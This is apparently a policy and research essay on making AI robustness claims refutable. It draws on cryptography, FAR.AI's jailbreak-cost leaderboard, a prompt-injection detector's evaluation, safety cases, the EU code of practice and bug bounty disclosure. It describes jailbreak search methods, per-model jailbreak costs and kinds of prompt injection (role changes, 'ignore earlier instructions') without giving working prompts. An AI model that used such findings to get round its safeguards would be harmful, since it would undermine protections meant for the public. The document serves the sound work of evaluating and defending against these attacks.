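Researchers disagree about whether a defense should have to survive the strongest attacker anyone can devise. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, defend that standard and warn that another decade of research might bring no meaningful progress. They gave the 2026 conference version, *Position*, a stronger title, which says that work on language models "is not making any progress".

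Their argument starts from image classifiers. Researchers have still not solved robustness there, even though errors are easy to define, the attacker has a fixed limit, and gradients help find the worst case. With language models, people disagree about what counts as harmful, attackers may write anything or even change the weights, and the best attacks often come from people, so defenders can't search for them automatically. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat. *Claudini* may weaken the point about automatic search, although it compared its algorithms only with other automated attacks.

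Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved, because most models still produce harmful text under attack. They also argue that rare successful attacks will matter more as models become more capable.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider the question from a company's point of view. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company gives up by using a robust model. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks give the robust model no more trouble than other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then have equal error rates when

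$$(1-p)(1-A)+p = 1-A+z, \quad\text{so}\quad z=pA$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. Robust training often lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points, and it is also expensive. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and should reduce the risk in other ways, such as changing the system around the model.

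The conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack does. If it does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, then by the same calculation the robust model is worthwhile even if it loses up to 48 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves borrowed money where the lender can't recover it. The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers are likely to try more often once an attack works.

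Eykholt and colleagues object that many published attacks skip the hardest steps. One attack, on a system that detects suspicious access to hospital records, assumes that a doctor or nurse has the detection model and knows at least 30% of a week's access requests. That is about 24,700 requests, while a physician who worked all seven days would see only about 140 patients. They also report that existing attacks send queries unlike those of ordinary users, so simple monitoring can stop them early. However, those attacks were not designed to avoid monitoring, so this result has the same weakness as other tests against attackers who do not adapt.

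Part of the dispute comes from mixing different kinds of claims. *AutoDojo* describes attacks with full knowledge and ample resources as showing what is breakable "in principle". Such an attack refutes an absolute claim, but it does not show how much money a company will lose. A company that relies on monitoring is making a claim about rates or costs, and needs separate evidence for it. Both kinds of claim matter, because the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every system it tested but needed far more expert time for some than for others.

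*Position* raises a harder problem for those who rely on the whole system. As companies add more layers and keep the details secret, outsiders can no longer test the defenses rigorously, so the system may seem secure partly because it hasn't been scrutinized. The case for assuming a worst-case attacker is also stronger for open models and protected pictures, which have no surrounding system to catch someone who keeps trying.

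## How to write a claim that evidence can refute

Cryptographers usually state the strength of a scheme as the work needed to break it. A scheme with 128-bit security should take an attacker about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, and anyone who finds an attack that takes fewer steps shows that the figure was too high. AI developers cannot use the same mathematics, but they can make similar claims about how much work it should take to break a safety method.

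### Assumptions that a public challenge can test

A security proof in cryptography normally shows that either a scheme is secure or some assumption is false. A typical assumption is that nobody can factor the product of two large primes in a reasonable time. *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) points out that such a proof is hard to rely on if nobody could show that the assumption is false. The proof is also circular if the assumption is no weaker than "this scheme is secure".

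Naor describes an assumption as the claim that no attacker with running time t can solve problems of size n with probability above ε. To test it, someone publishes a challenge, such as the product of two secret primes. The challenge should be easy to create, and its answer should be easy to check, ideally by anyone. If the assumption is false, someone must be able to solve the challenge with high probability, and a solution must provide a way to break the assumption.

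A single product of two primes does not meet these conditions. Suppose two products in a million are easy to factor and ε is one in a million. The assumption is then false, but a randomly chosen product would almost certainly be hard, so the challenge would stay unsolved. Naor solves this by offering a large set of numbers, described compactly by a hash function, and accepting a factorization of any of them. With a million products, the chance that at least one is easy is 86%.

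Naor grades assumptions by how much work it takes to check a refutation. Checking an answer to the factoring challenge takes little work even when ε is tiny. For other assumptions, the work grows in proportion to 1/ε. Some attacks are interactive, such as forging a signature after requesting signatures on other messages. There seems to be no fixed challenge for these, so the checker has to run the attacker's program. A few assumptions fit none of the grades because it is unclear whether an attacker has won.

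Claims about language models also vary in how easily evidence can refute them. If a developer claims that no input will make an open model reveal a particular password, an attacker can refute the claim with one input that anyone can run. Checking a claim about an attack's success rate requires running the attack on new targets. Nobody can check a claim that a model gives attackers no "meaningful help" until the developer defines that phrase.

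Public challenges can refute claims in machine learning, as one did for InstaHide, a 2020 method meant to allow training on private pictures without revealing them. InstaHide blends each picture with others and randomly flips the signs of pixel values. Its developers published a set of encoded pictures as a challenge, and a team led by Nicholas Carlini reconstructed recognizable versions of the originals. Only someone with the originals could measure how accurate the reconstructions were, so the result was harder for the public to check than the answer to a factoring problem.

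### HAWK and the value of a stated number

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is authentic. Its designers submitted it to the US standards agency NIST, which was seeking schemes that resist quantum computers. HAWK uses a secret transformation to disguise a simple lattice (a regular grid of points in 512 to 2,048 dimensions, depending on the version). An attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures.

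The *HAWK* specification (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) claims specific NIST security levels for two key sizes, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. It also includes a smaller version, HAWK-256, "to act as a cryptanalytic target". The security proof relies on a lattice problem that is easy to solve at HAWK's actual settings, so the designers used the proof to support the general design and chose the key sizes based on the best known attacks. The claimed security levels are therefore estimates that a better attack could lower.

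One possible refutation was known in advance. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the disguised lattice could recover keys at least quadratically faster, which would halve the number of security bits.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to obtain such a symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The table gives the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key. The figures for the two larger versions come from the technical paper on the attack, Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*.

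| Version | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half, because keys would have to be twice as long to restore the original security. The exponents in the table fell by less, between 28% and 41%. But lowering an exponent by one halves the computation needed, so attacking HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times less computation.

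An attack on HAWK-512 that takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still impractical, but it refuted the designers' estimate because they had stated it as a number. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that the team withdrew HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that HAWK was not completely broken but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

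The small challenge version made the refutation easy to check. Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for such an attack and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, was much harder to check. It needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

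AI developers could also publish a small version of a defense for outsiders to attack. But no formula links the strength of a small filter to that of a large one, as one does for HAWK-256 and the larger versions of HAWK.

HAWK's precise specification also exposed other claims about it to refutation. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a claim about additional security properties. The definitions of these properties let an attacker register any public key they choose, and HAWK's reference software barely checks such keys. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes another algorithm for recovering keys. If four unproved mathematical assumptions hold, it would be far faster than Anthropic's as keys grow, so the figures in the right-hand column may also be too high.

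HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached a result similar to Claude's later that week. An estimate of the computing resources needed to break a scheme can therefore become outdated quickly if it is based on known attacks, which is a reason to put a date on it.

### Why AI defenses have no comparable assumption

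Some cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Mathematicians can study factoring separately from any of these schemes, and one result about it applies to many of them. Refusal training has no separate problem of this kind to rely on, so the only available assumption is that this particular model will refuse, which is the same as the claim it is supposed to support.

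Some of the most trusted cryptography has the same weakness. Naor notes that AES does not seem to rest on any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". People trust it because it has withstood attack since 2001. AES has not changed in that time, but AI developers replace their models and filters every few months, so failed attacks on one version are weaker evidence that the next is secure.

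Cryptographers can also choose a longer key, which makes slightly more work for users and can make vastly more for attackers. This is why doubling the length of HAWK's keys would have restored its security. No known setting does this for a refusal-trained model or a filter. A larger model may be harder to fool, but nobody can calculate by how much.

For most AI defenses, a statement of the resources needed to break them can only summarize what attackers have used so far or estimate what a particular method of attack would require. Undetectable text watermarks are a partial exception, because their proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions but do not cover rewriting of the text.

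### A price for a jailbreak

The research organization FAR.AI used the second approach in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for leading models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester put together.

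The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

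An answer counted as a successful attack only if it complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information the researchers had listed for that request. In a check against 600 human labels, this automatic scoring wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The success counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

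The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\;\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\;\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\;r$$

Here c̄ is the average price of a query. The attacker tries each combination on K₁ = 8 requests, and the share s̄ that does well enough gets a full test of K = 103 requests. The expression in brackets is therefore the average number of queries per combination. V is the set of combinations tested, and w_v is the estimated chance that combination v passes both stages, so the fraction is the average number of combinations the attacker must try. The factor r raises the estimate if the successful combinations are near-duplicates.

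For example, suppose a query costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first stage, one in 50 passes both, and r is 1. The attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per combination and tries 50 combinations, for a total of 875 queries, or about $44.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of random search |
|---|---|---|---|
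| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 per domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 per domain |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since the two sets of attacks had similar patterns of success across models and domains. An attacker with the same experience would need far fewer queries than the number used to calculate the price.

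The $58 is also an average, and about 39% of attackers who search at random would succeed after spending less than half that amount. The figure depends on how the attacker searches, too. If the attacker skips the first stage and gives every combination the full test, the median cost across Grok's five domains rises from $164 to $925. Timm and colleagues changed several such settings, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

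For models where they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to estimate an upper bound on how common such jailbreaks could be among random combinations. From this bound, they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This claim is too strong because the calculation covers only attackers who search these combinations at random. Grok and Gemini have the same figure for biology, so it does not show that Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than they are in that domain.

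The largest omission is attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues left these out because they were too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore support only a claim about fixed attacks. The prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they include query costs but not human labor. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

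### A template, applied to BrowseSafe-Guard

BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector that screens web pages for prompt injections, is a useful test case for wording a claim. Chen and colleagues tested it on 9,175 pages, each with and without an injection. When the pages were in Markdown, a simplified text format, it classified 93.21% of them correctly and wrongly flagged 7.40% of the clean ones. Because half the pages were clean, it must have flagged 93.8% of the attacked ones. The same calculation gives about 98% for pages in HTML, the code that browsers read.

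A company could turn this into the claim that BrowseSafe-Guard "blocks 94% of prompt injections". The table shows that claim rewritten in ten parts. The thresholds and the expiry date are illustrative, and Chen and colleagues have not committed to them.

| Part of the claim | Wording for BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|
| Protected property | The October 2026 text detector flags at least 93% of Markdown pages that contain a prompt injection |
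| Attacker's aim | To get an injection past the detector |
| Knowledge | The attacker does not know about the detector |
| Access | The attacker can put text on a web page but cannot see how the detector or agent responds |
| Budget | One attempt per page |
| Scoring rule | Share of attacked pages flagged, on pages collected and selected in the same way as the test set |
| Cost to ordinary use | The detector flags at most 8% of the same pages without an injection |
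| Tests and their power | 93.8% of 9,175 attacked pages flagged; a detector with a true rate of 92% would almost never score so high |
| Refutation condition | The detector flags 910 or fewer of 1,000 new attacked pages, or more than 100 of their 1,000 clean versions |
| Expiry date | March 31, 2027, or any earlier change to the detector or the page format |

The refutation condition allows for chance variation. If the true detection rate is exactly 93%, a sample of 1,000 pages will produce 910 or fewer detections only about 1% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 90%, the sample will produce 910 or fewer detections about 87% of the time. A developer who wants to catch smaller declines needs a larger sample. The calculation assumes that the pages are independent, so the new sample should not consist of many copies of a few injections.

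Chen and colleagues took most of their injections from real websites, but they kept a page only if at least four of six votes by language models identified an injection. The test set therefore leaves out injections that these models tend to miss. If the claim didn't state this selection rule, readers would take the 93% to cover every injection on the web.

The mix of attacks also has to stay the same. Across the models Chen and colleagues tested, switching to Markdown reduced detection by 14 to 16 percentage points for some kinds of injection, such as those that give the agent a new role, but by only 4 points for injections that openly tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions. If attackers shift toward the first group, the average detection rate may fall even though the detector is unchanged. That would change the population, so the developer would need to test again before renewing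 the claim.

Later results would refute the new wording if the detector flagged only 890 of 1,000 fresh pages from January 2027, selected in the same way and with a similar mix of attacks, or if it flagged 120 of 1,000 clean pages. Correcting an error in the original labels could also undermine the claim, if it brought the measured rate below 93%.

The adaptive attacks described earlier, which succeeded on 84.18% of tasks within 64 attempts, would not refute this claim because they fall outside its limits on knowledge, access and budget. The shorter claim that the detector "blocks 94% of prompt injections" doesn't specify these limits, so critics could call it false and the developer could call the attacks irrelevant.

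Robustness to adaptive attackers, who see the result of each attempt, needs a separate claim. The evidence would support the claim that such an attacker succeeds on at most 87% of tasks within 64 attempts against an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and protected by BrowseSafe-Guard. A new attack would refute this claim if it succeeded on 95% of a large sample of comparable tasks within 64 attempts, but not if it needed 500 attempts to reach that rate.

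A refutation condition is of little use if nobody outside the company can test it, so the company has to give outsiders access to the detector or let an independent tester run it. The claim also needs a version number, so that readers can tell which version an attack refuted. The HAWK specification is a good model because it lists each revision, including a change to a security assumption after other researchers had found an easy way around it.

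### Claims that are true but useless

A developer could use this template to make a claim so narrow that it is always true but useless. The BrowseSafe-Guard claim comes close. It concerns injections that do not adapt. Few of those worked on Chen and colleagues' agent even without the detector, so blocking them prevented few successful attacks. A customer who wants protection from a determined attacker would learn more from the unimpressive figure of 87%.

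A claim that follows the template may still be too narrow to matter, but readers can see how narrow it is. A customer who reads "one attempt" and "does not know about the detector" can see that the number doesn't answer their question, which is harder to see when the claim is only that the detector blocks 94% of injections. Precise wording also makes it harder for developers to switch to a narrower claim after an attack succeeds, as SABRE's developers did.

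Developers can reduce the problem by specifying the attacker before they run the tests. They should start from the harm users fear, work out what knowledge, access and budget someone would need to cause it, and give the test attacker the same. If they can only run a weaker test, they can publish its result next to the claim users need and mark that claim as untested. Herley's demand that people state in advance when a security measure should make a difference serves the same purpose.

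A narrow claim can still be useful as a step toward a broader one. Nobody planned to use HAWK-256 to protect real messages, but breaking it gave strong evidence about the larger versions. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards also makes a narrow claim, since it covers only fixed attacks. A safeguard that fails it is also vulnerable to an attacker who can adapt, because that attacker could use the same attacks, but passing doesn't show that the safeguard would withstand adaptive ones.

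### Claims that might guide attackers

Attackers can also learn from a precise claim where the protection ends. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model may look for another that will help, and a public ranking with prices makes that search easier. This drawback is real but limited, because a capable attacker could discover for a few hundred dollars that Grok and Gemini were vulnerable. Customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests, so they gain more from the publication.

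Developers and testers can publish the limits of a defense without releasing a working attack. Timm and colleagues released success counts and costs but removed details that might enable misuse. They gave companies an unredacted version before publication and offer it to governments and established security researchers on request. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, roughly a month before making it public. In both cases, someone other than the attacker could check the result.

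How much to disclose depends on what attackers would learn. The wording for BrowseSafe-Guard reveals that it was tested against attackers who do not adapt, which helps a serious attacker little because they would try adapting first anyway. Saying that a filter misses requests in a particular language would be more dangerous, so the developer should fix that gap before describing it. Until then, the developer can limit the public claim to the languages in which the filter has passed its tests, without saying which others it failed.

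Delaying disclosure of a weakness helps less when no fix is possible, as with protective noise on published pictures or an open model people have already downloaded. Secrecy may slow some attackers, but it also leaves people relying on protection they no longer have. They need to know that the claim has failed, even if the attack's details stay private.

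## Reporting standards and whether they work

Several existing standards already require parts of a refutable claim. Some apply to research papers and others to companies, and most are voluntary.

### Guidelines and code for research papers

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines for people who test image-classifier defenses and people who review the resulting papers. The guidelines include a checklist that sorts errors into three groups. Errors in the first group, such as leaving out the threat model or attacking only part of the defense, can invalidate any claim. The second group covers common errors that don't apply to every defense, such as stopping an attack too early. Researchers should check for this by confirming that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the attack's success rate. The third group covers special cases. For instance, anyone who invents a new attack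 should first try it on a defense already known to be broken.

Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list mechanically. They called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense could probably satisfy all of them, and one of the strongest defenses at the time, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, did not satisfy every item.

Adaptive tests had become nearly universal by 2020, although their use began rising before the guidelines came out. The norm had led developers to run adaptive tests but had not ensured that they ran them well, as Tramèr and colleagues showed that year by breaking thirteen defenses.

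Under the guidelines, researchers should also release their code and the exact model they tested, with a one-line command that runs the whole defense. Checking a claim without code is slow. In the 2018 study of nine defenses, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them. In 2020, Tramèr's team could get the source code for all thirteen defenses in its study, either publicly or on request, and searched it for weaknesses.

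Released evaluation code also let Carlini find the error in SABRE, the 2024 defense whose developers had ignored the advice to run adaptive attacks. Code lets other people find mistakes the developers don't know about, whereas a checklist works only if developers apply it competently to their own work. But the code has to run, and *AutoAdvExBench* could reproduce only 22% of the defense papers it examined.

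### When a checklist becomes a certificate

A checklist can mislead developers who use it as a test. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that nevertheless used the list to test randomized defenses. If none of the signs appeared, developers concluded that the robustness did not come mainly from masking.

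Popovic and colleagues retested one of these defenses, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its original paper had reported none of the five signs. They adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, then attacked them with changes of up to 4/255. Under ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust.

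The same reversal occurred in all 16 comparisons with PGD, across two types of network. The noise raised accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.12% to 82.02% in this example, but the gain in robustness came from masking.

A warning sign is good evidence that a test is faulty, but the absence of one is good evidence that a test is sound only if faulty tests nearly always produce a sign. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that averages over the noise, and acknowledge that this may still miss some cases. Zimmermann and colleagues' check, which plants a known weakness for the attack to find, is more informative, although two flawed tests also passed it.

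### Government principles and safety cases

The UK government has published advice for companies. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps, with a template of questions to go with them:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep protection effective over time.
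3. Collect evidence, and have outsiders either run tests or review the company's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The first step turns a usage policy into a claim about safeguards. In the institute's example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" them from doing so with the model. Read literally, this is an absolute claim that one successful attack would refute. By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A company that wants to meet the requirement therefore has to restate it as a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum effort needed to carry one out.

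A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical developer. The developer has experts attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort evading them takes, then uses that estimate in a quantitative model of how much the safeguards reduce misuse.

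Suppose such a case assumes that an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and that 95% of would-be attackers give up sooner. If someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can use in ten minutes, the first assumption is false and the company has to reconsider its decision to offer the model. A separate test report might not affect any decision, so this is an advantage of safety cases. The second assumption is much harder to check because nobody can count the people who would have misused the model but gave up, so a safety case can look precise while depending on a number that evidence is unlikely to correct.

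### The European code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to a legal duty to document robustness. Its safety chapter covers models that pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. The act's obligations are binding, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

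More than 25 companies signed the GPAI Code of Practice, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to TechInformed, Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The European Commission promises in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission started enforcing AI Act rules in August 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect.

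Signatories must use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. The code does not translate "sufficiently" into a success rate or an attacker's budget. It is much more specific about documentation. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- how it ran and scored its tests, and what access and resources the testers had
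- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the limitations of each safeguard
- the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the risk acceptable would no longer hold.

The last item is close to a refutation condition. If a company writes that its reasoning depends on nobody finding a universal jailbreak in less than a day, the AI Office can tell when the reasoning has failed. But a company could also write that its reasoning would fail if "attack methods improved substantially", which is too vague to test.

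The public may see neither version, because companies have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only "as necessary". A regulator could therefore have a precise claim while customers and researchers see a vague one.

### What companies put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

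Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Many companies also promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. If a company hasn't said how well a safeguard must work, test results can't show that the safeguard falls short.

The ratings cover written commitments, not what companies do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. A company with a thin document could have strong safeguards, but outsiders would have little basis for saying so.

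The law may even discourage precision. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop 95% of a defined set of attacks than a promise to provide "appropriate" safeguards.

Similar gaps occur in claims about particular models. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers typically leave out of several kinds of claim. The last column of the table matches these gaps to the parts of a refutable claim described in the previous section.

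| Example of a claim | What developers typically leave out | What a reader can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold | Scoring rule and range of requests |
| Outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons above a threshold | Test protocol and reasons for the threshold | Testers' access and budget; what would have counted as failure |
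| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks and the scoring guide | Whether the attacks were adapted to the model |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Clear methods and independent access | Nearly every part |

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. The pattern is plausible, but their table shows what they judge to be typical, not a count of documents.

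Two companies' system cards from 2026 would be hard to compare even if both were complete, because the companies chose different tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports on refusal with the production filters off, and the model fails its adaptive tests if any of n attempts succeeds. The card therefore specifies the attacker's access and budget, and how the tests are scored. If OpenAI added the highest success rate it expects from such an attacker, it would be making a refutable claim about future attacks.

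Anthropic keeps updating the multi-message tests in its Claude Sonnet 5 system card, which prevents old attacks from dominating the score. But readers then need to know which test version, as well as which model version, produced each score, or they can't tell whether the model improved or the test became easier.

Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK institute and another outside group published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure so far. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

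Outsiders also can't repeat OpenAI's test of the model's refusals alone, because they can't switch off the filters. The European code addresses this by requiring companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, a status the company itself has to justify in its report to the AI Office.

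### The NeurIPS proposal

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of the safety claims in each paper about a highly capable model. For each claim, researchers would state its scope, the material needed to check it and the remaining uncertainties. The strength of the claim would depend on who can see that material:

- If the prompts, code and scoring rules are public, the paper can make an ordinary empirical claim.
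- If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine the material, and the paper could make a strong but qualified claim.
- If even confidential review is impossible, the claim could appear only as context. It could not support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

Under the proposal, a company could still keep evidence secret, but could no longer use it to support a strong scientific conclusion. NeurIPS controls only the papers it accepts, though, so a company could avoid the conference's rules by putting the same claim in a system card.

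Confidential review also depends on the reviewers' independence. If a company chose them and could withdraw their access, they would have a reason to be lenient. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose a network of approved hosts for secure reviews. The European code addresses the same problem by requiring companies to publish their criteria for selecting outside evaluators.

### Minimum standards and independent tests

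Unlike a broad safety case, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard tests a narrow requirement. Timm and colleagues require that no known or easily discovered combination of the jailbreaks in their collection can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that companies can meet this standard with defenses that competitors have already publicly described and deployed.

This test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports another universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. So at least two models that did not fail the Minimal Standard were vulnerable to other attacks.

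The standard excludes adaptive attacks, so these results don't contradict it. But a customer who treated a pass as proof of robustness would repeat the mistake that Popovic and colleagues found.

The test can also show whether a new version has fixed an old weakness. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Someone who looked only at biology would have thought the safeguards had improved in every domain.

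Independent testers have less reason than developers to stop after a weak attack fails. Their results still depend on time and access, so a failed outside attack needs the same description of budget and method as an internal one. A shared standard would make results easier to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban found that companies applied no single set of safety tests consistently and used different threat models, numbers of attempts and judges.

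### Registering a test before running it

A tester can register a plan with a third party before seeing any results, as researchers do for many medical trials. The plan can fix the number of attempts, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend, along with the scoring rule, the sample size and the result that would count as a failure.

Registration makes it harder to choose a favorable budget afterward or leave out the attacks that worked. It can help even without outside enforcement. In Desyatirikov's watermark test, a condition set in advance ruled out reporting a suggestive result as a clear detection.

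Testers can register the budget and rules in advance and leave the attacks open. They should not register every attack, because an adaptive attacker has to respond to what happens, and a fixed script would turn the test into a static benchmark. Registration does not make an attacker competent, so the plan should also include a check that the attacker can break a deliberately weakened defense.

### Bounties and the conflict over disclosure

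A bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It can attract more kinds of expertise than a company employs, but it provides public evidence only if the company publishes the results. Anthropic published the results of its 2025 challenge, including the universal jailbreak that ended its clean record. If participants must stay silent, the public can't tell whether nobody won the bounty or many people did.

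Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that silence about jailbreaks is common. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement even covers weaknesses the company has already fixed. Both companies grade submissions by rules participants can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't accept jailbreaks in their programs for reporting security flaws.

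Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programs are poorly suited to jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several fields to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both have a stake in this, because Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

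The companies have reason to be cautious, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone cause great harm before a fix is ready. This risk justifies delaying publication and keeping the prompt and the model's answers private. It is a weaker reason for hiding the number of successful attacks, or for keeping a weakness secret forever once it is fixed.

Anthropic already uses a more open approach for cyberattack jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company set up this channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities. This is only one case, but government pressure seems to have led to more open reporting when years of voluntary guidance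 had not.

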